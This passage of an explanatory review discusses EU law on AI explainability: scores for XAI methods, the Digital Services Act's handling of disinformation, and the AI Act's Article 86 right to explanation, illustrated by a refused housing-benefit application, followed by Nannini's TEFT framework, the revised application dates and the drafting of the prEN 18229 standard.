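| Gives fine detail | 2 | 3 | 3 |

LIME, which Nannini and colleagues called intuitive, does worst. Because its stability is low, two applicants with almost identical profiles could get different reasons for the same result. DiCE has the same problem, so a company using it would need to check that it did not give similar applicants conflicting advice. SHAP does much better, but its top marks are for exact values, and the approximations that companies often use can be less faithful. The exercise excludes models that people can understand without a separate explanation tool, so it does not cover GAMs used as the decision-making model.

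These scores are expert opinion and only rank the chosen methods against one another. ChatGPT produced the first set, and Sovrano and colleagues changed all of them after consulting the literature. They say that a good score does not prove legal compliance. They also leave out how a company presents an explanation because, they say, the law mainly concerns its content and reasonable clarity, and can address an "average" patient or customer. Nannini and his co-authors want explanations adapted to their context and tested on the people who receive them. Sovrano and colleagues may be right about the legal minimum, but a faithful list of Shapley values can satisfy their criteria and still leave an applicant unsure what to do.

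Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, start instead from a real system that helps hospital coordinators decide which patients to move when beds run out. Among other things, it predicts how much longer patients will need intensive care. The coordinators always make the decision themselves. The research team included two people from the company developing the system and two specialists in the AI Act, one of them a former appeals court judge.

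Hummel and colleagues argue that the Act concentrates on providers and deployers and includes little about what the people operating a system need. The recruiter's missing column is another example of this omission. It is serious in a hospital because the coordinator is responsible for the decision that the explanation is supposed to inform. Hummel and colleagues think explanation researchers can represent these users when companies implement the Act. They accept that compliance also requires risk management, legal assessment and technical standards.

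### The Digital Services Act and disinformation

Nannini's work on the DSA concerns a different kind of explanation, a platform's account of its effects on society. The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, a tenth of its population. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), these services must assess the systemic risks from their design, algorithms and use, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

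*Beyond phase-in*, published in the journal AI and Ethics in April 2024, assesses the impact of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) on disinformation. Bonel, Nannini and colleagues built on that analysis in *Machine Learning-powered Assessments of the EU Digital Services Act* (2024), a position paper for a machine learning conference. They review the DSA's provisions and existing criticism of them, then propose ways to measure whether the law works, but do not measure its effects themselves.

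Their main criticism resembles Nannini's complaint about explainability. The DSA requires platforms to assess "systemic risk" without setting a clear method, so a platform could choose indicators that make its own risks look small. Independent auditors must check the platforms every year, but the platforms pay them and control much of the information they see. The auditors also tend to examine whether a platform followed the right procedure rather than whether its measures reduced harm.

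Another criticism, from Bonel and colleagues, is that Article 17 of the DSA does not directly and explicitly address shadow banning, when a platform makes someone's posts less visible without telling them. The legal text is stronger than they suggest, since it requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for moderation decisions and expressly covers the demotion of content. Enforcement is the harder part, because a user who receives no notice may never discover the decision. The 2024 map of five laws omits Article 17, so it understates what the DSA gives individual users.

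Bonel and colleagues propose using machine learning to fill the gaps. Researchers could compare how false stories spread before and after a platform changes its recommendation system, or use automated browsers that pose as different users to see which advertisements each receives. Bonel and colleagues acknowledge obstacles to both methods. Platforms may cite privacy or commercial secrecy to withhold data, and several EU laws took effect at around the same time, so it is difficult to tell which one caused a change.

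Enforcement has since become more active, with mixed results for disinformation. In February 2025 the Commission and the Board endorsed bringing a voluntary code on disinformation into the DSA's framework, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026), which also describes platforms' transparency reports as repetitive and vague. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* reports that, without guidance from the Commission, the quality of audits under the code cannot be measured. A second round of DSA audits covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But EFCSN, a European fact-checkers' network, complained in *Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk* (2025) that platforms had spent the past year retreating from the problem.

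The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million over misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to public data. The last two are similar to problems Bonel and colleagues had worried about, but the fine did not concern X's handling of disinformation.

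## What does the AI Act's right to explanation give a person?

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024), Nannini asked what this right gives people in practice. He collected points of dispute from legal, technical and ethical papers on the EU right to explanation, and found that most of them persisted in the final AI Act.

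### How the right entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no right to explanation. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee suggested one in September 2022, but the Council left it out. Parliament then included it as Article 68c in the negotiating position it adopted on 14 June 2023, though Nannini dates this to the end of that year. The right remained in the text after negotiations ended that December, and became Article 86 when the text was renumbered in April 2024. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes some of the credit in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

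Negotiators strengthened the right in one respect. As late as February 2024, the draft only let people "request" an explanation, but the final Act gives them a right to "obtain" one. Cardiff University's blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* points out that people can already request anything from a company, and the company can refuse.

Lawmakers also narrowed the right. Parliament's version covered the "main parameters" of the decision and the "related input data", two phrases that Nannini and his co-authors had found unclear in their hiring example. The final text changes "main parameters" to "main elements" and drops "related input data". People who want to see the data behind a decision have to rely on the GDPR, which gives them access to their personal data.

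### A refused benefit, question by question

Nannini sets out five questions that determine whether Article 86 applies. Suppose a city uses AI software to screen applications for housing benefit. The software estimates each household's income from several sets of records and recommends approval or refusal, then a caseworker decides. The software estimates one applicant's income at €2,100 a month, above the limit of €1,900, and the caseworker refuses her application.

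Nannini first asks whether the system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so the city's software qualifies. A program that only applied a formula written by officials would probably not count as AI. Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. It also excludes AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as those that manage road traffic or the water supply, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes.

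Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance treats a specific recommendation as playing a "decisive role", which rules out this exemption. Software that only pointed the caseworker to relevant records might qualify. The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt, although it must document its reasons and register the system. An applicant who disagrees would have to persuade a regulator or court that the provider was wrong.

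The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises housing assistance, so the applicant has a good case. Parliament's version would have made that case easier by including harm to "socio-economic well-being". The city might argue that the software mattered too little for the right to apply, because the caseworker had other reasons. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the software's output, but Recital 171, in the preamble, describes decisions "based mainly upon" it.

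The fourth question is whether the GDPR already gives the applicant an explanation, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't. It once seemed that organisations could easily avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off the result. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after a credit agency scored them. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the city's caseworkers almost always follow the software, the applicant can probably rely on the GDPR. If her caseworker really weighed the evidence, Article 86 applies instead.

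The applicant is unlikely to know which of these happened, so she would be wise to cite both laws. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. *SCHUFA* probably added to this by bringing more decisions under the GDPR.

Finally, Nannini asks whether an explanation would disclose trade secrets, and advises organisations to protect them with access restrictions and confidentiality agreements. Article 86 has no specific exception for trade secrets, only a general one for restrictions in other laws. The Court of Justice addressed the issue under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the mobile customer and the credit check. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court also suggested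 that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A court would probably take a similar approach to Article 86.

Even if the applicant passes all five tests, the explanation she receives could be detailed or vague. The city might write that the software estimated her income at €2,100 and that the caseworker accepted the figure. She could then see that the software had counted a one-off insurance payment as monthly income, and appeal. Or the city might write that software "assisted in assessing your financial circumstances" and that income was the main element of the decision. She would learn almost nothing, but the city could claim to have covered both items Article 86 requires.

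### The gaps Nannini found

Nannini's main objection is that the Act doesn't provide a way to measure whether an explanation is sufficient. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and avoid relying on it too much. Neither of these articles, nor Article 72 on monitoring systems after they go on sale, includes a way to judge whether an explanation is relevant, complete or useful for contesting a decision. As in the 2023 review, Nannini expects some providers to take advantage of this.

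Nannini is right about the articles, but he doesn't discuss the most helpful sentence in Recital 171, which says an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. This is close to the functional test Selbst and Powles proposed for the GDPR, and the city's vague letter would fail it. A court could use the recital to interpret "meaningful".

Some of his references also follow draft numbering. The provision on a system's ability to explain its output is Article 13(3)(b)(iv) in the final Act, not (iiia), and the one on interpreting output is Article 14(4)(c), not 14(3)(c). The first provision matters for the applicant because it requires providers to describe a system's explanatory capabilities only "where applicable". A firm could therefore sell the city software that has none, but the city would still owe her an explanation because Article 86 puts that duty on the deployer.

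Nannini also argues that broad confidentiality rules protect providers to the public's detriment. The final text supports this less well, because two of the articles he cites, 53 and 55, concern general-purpose models, and Article 78 mainly requires authorities to protect the secrets that companies share with them. None of these articles entitles the city to withhold its reasons from an applicant.

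His third complaint is that affected people have little say in how oversight works, which could leave it to providers, deployers and regulators. He cites Uber and Ola drivers in the Netherlands, who went to court with the support of Worker Info Exchange. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that the platforms had violated drivers' rights in several instances, including some where algorithms had helped to terminate their accounts. It also rejected trade secrets as a reason to deny drivers their data. Few benefit claimants have an organisation like that to support them. The AI Act sets up an advisory forum that includes civil society and lets anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, but claimants still have no role in deciding what a useful refusal letter would contain.

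Nannini also objects that the Act relies mostly on voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems it doesn't class as high-risk. The line between high-risk and other systems can look arbitrary to the people affected. Annex III includes AI that assesses risk for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, so if a car insurer's AI rejects a driver, the driver has no right to an explanation under Article 86 and must rely on the GDPR.

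### The TEFT framework

Nannini proposes a remedy, the Transparency-Explainability Functionality and Tensions (TEFT) framework, which maps who gains and who loses from disclosure. It divides the people involved into three groups with different goals.

| | Providers and deployers | Oversight bodies | Affected individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stay competitive, which favours secrecy | Enforce the law | Protect their rights, which favours disclosure |
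| Benefits | Protected trade secrets, lower costs, less liability | Legal compliance that leaves room for innovation | Enough knowledge to contest a decision |
| Costs | A reputation for ignoring people's rights | Salaries for auditors and AI experts | Time and money spent on understanding and appealing |
| Possible harm if they succeed | Fines and bad publicity when people get hurt | Oversight so heavy that it discourages development | Too much information to find what matters |
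| Possible harm if they fail | Exposed secrets and more liability | Explanations that nobody can check, uneven enforcement | No useful explanation, so no way to use their rights |

These interests affect explanations differently in three settings. In internal monitoring, the city's supplier uses explanations to debug its own software, with little legal or commercial risk. In oversight, it gives a regulator detailed and accurate information under confidentiality rules. Explaining a decision to the applicant carries the most risk for the supplier, because she could publish the explanation or use it in court.

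Nannini concludes that companies should disclose only selected parts of a system. For example, the city could show how the software combines income and household size without revealing the rest of the model. It could also publish how often applicants contest decisions and how often the city reverses them, or release anonymised examples of past cases. He wants companies to plan these disclosures from the design stage onwards, and to reveal more once people are subject to the system than during early research.

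Nannini acknowledges that the framework is conceptual and untested, and he leaves metrics and thresholds for costs and benefits to future work. For now, it can help a regulator notice a conflict of interest but not decide how much disclosure is enough.

It also fits the benefit case badly. It groups providers with deployers and assumes that both want secrecy to stay competitive, but a city has no competitors and may be as frustrated by its supplier's secrecy as the applicant is. The paper is also inconsistent about how much detail she should receive. In the diagram, Nannini suggests less detailed explanations for non-experts, to avoid overwhelming them, but in the text Nannini writes that they may need more detail than auditors do. Nannini also suggests that accuracy may not be a priority in internal monitoring, but a developer with an inaccurate explanation could easily fix the wrong thing.

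### Does compliance require explainable AI?

A 2023 study by Panigutti and colleagues suggests that the AI Act often doesn't require explainability. As Nannini summarises it, they examined software that monitors students during online exams and concluded that its makers could meet the transparency and oversight requirements with thorough documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures, without XAI techniques or a model that people can understand directly. They also pointed to many of the same weaknesses in current techniques as the 2023 review.

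This is a reasonable reading of Articles 13 and 14, which are meant to help deployers use a system properly, but it is less convincing for Article 86. The city can learn from a manual how often the software gets incomes wrong, but not why it got this one wrong. A caseworker who made up her own mind can explain her reasons without any XAI tool, but if she simply followed the recommendation, the city needs some way to find out what drove the software's estimate.

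Legal scholars disagree about whether such an explanation would mean much. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls rights like Article 86 a "reassuring but ultimately misleading response" to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) also identifies correlation-based logic as a barrier to understanding, but sees both innovative potential and structural weaknesses in Article 86. The mismatch may matter less to the refused applicant if the software got her income wrong, because she doesn't need to know how the software works to see that error. It would matter more if the software had flagged her as a fraud risk because she resembled other people in its training data.

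### When the duties begin

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so the right to explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

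The right may have little effect yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules for classifying them to December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. The Act also exempts operators of systems already in use when the high-risk rules take effect, unless the design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply. If the city bought its software in 2026 and never significantly changed it, the applicant might have no enforceable right under Article 86 for years. In the meantime, her best option is the GDPR, as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

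### From critic to drafter

Nannini is helping to write prEN 18229, a European standard meant to turn Articles 12 to 15 of the AI Act into technical requirements. Those articles cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. On his StandICT.eu profile, he describes himself as leading the parts on transparency, accuracy and robustness and co-leading the part on human oversight.

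He writes there that a "four-step transparency procedure" will give providers "concrete, verifiable design obligations rather than abstract goals". Such obligations would address much of his complaint about Article 13, but the profile doesn't list the four steps and the working drafts are confidential. The nearest public equivalent may be ISO/IEC 12792, a 2025 international standard that classifies the kinds of information an organisation can disclose about an AI system. A company that follows it is not presumed to comply with the AI Act.

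Progress on the standard has been slow. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues reported that prEN 18229, then in two parts, had not reached public enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. The committee was aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to speed up six of its most delayed drafts by publishing them straight after a successful enquiry vote. Nannini's profile describes a series of five parts and refers to their publication as still to come. Even after publication, companies can't use the standard to claim a presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

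Part of the difficulty is technical. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a white paper, notes that a standard needs methods that an assessor can audit and reproduce, but mature methods for AI are still emerging. Sapienza and Palmirani (2026), in *Explainability, Standardisation, and the AI Act*, worry that standards built around a single input and output will soon be out of date, because AI agents take long sequences of actions. Nannini and colleagues, who have a similar concern, note that when an agent emails someone or changes their account on another person's behalf, the person affected may not know that an AI was involved. If the city's software wrote to an employer, misread the reply and updated the applicant's file, an explanation of the final recommendation alone would not reveal the error.

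Critics also object to who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee members it had identified came from companies or consultancies. Because the drafts are confidential, outsiders can't easily check whether the committees' makeup influences the text. Even Nannini and colleagues, several of whom work on standards, had to describe most of the drafts by their general scope instead of quoting them. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but that case concerned finished standards.

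This is an awkward position for Nannini, who warned in 2024 that affected people had too little say. A good transparency standard could still help them indirectly by ensuring the city gets usable information from its supplier. But prEN 18229 covers Articles 12 to 15, not Article 86, so it won't determine what the city must tell the applicant.
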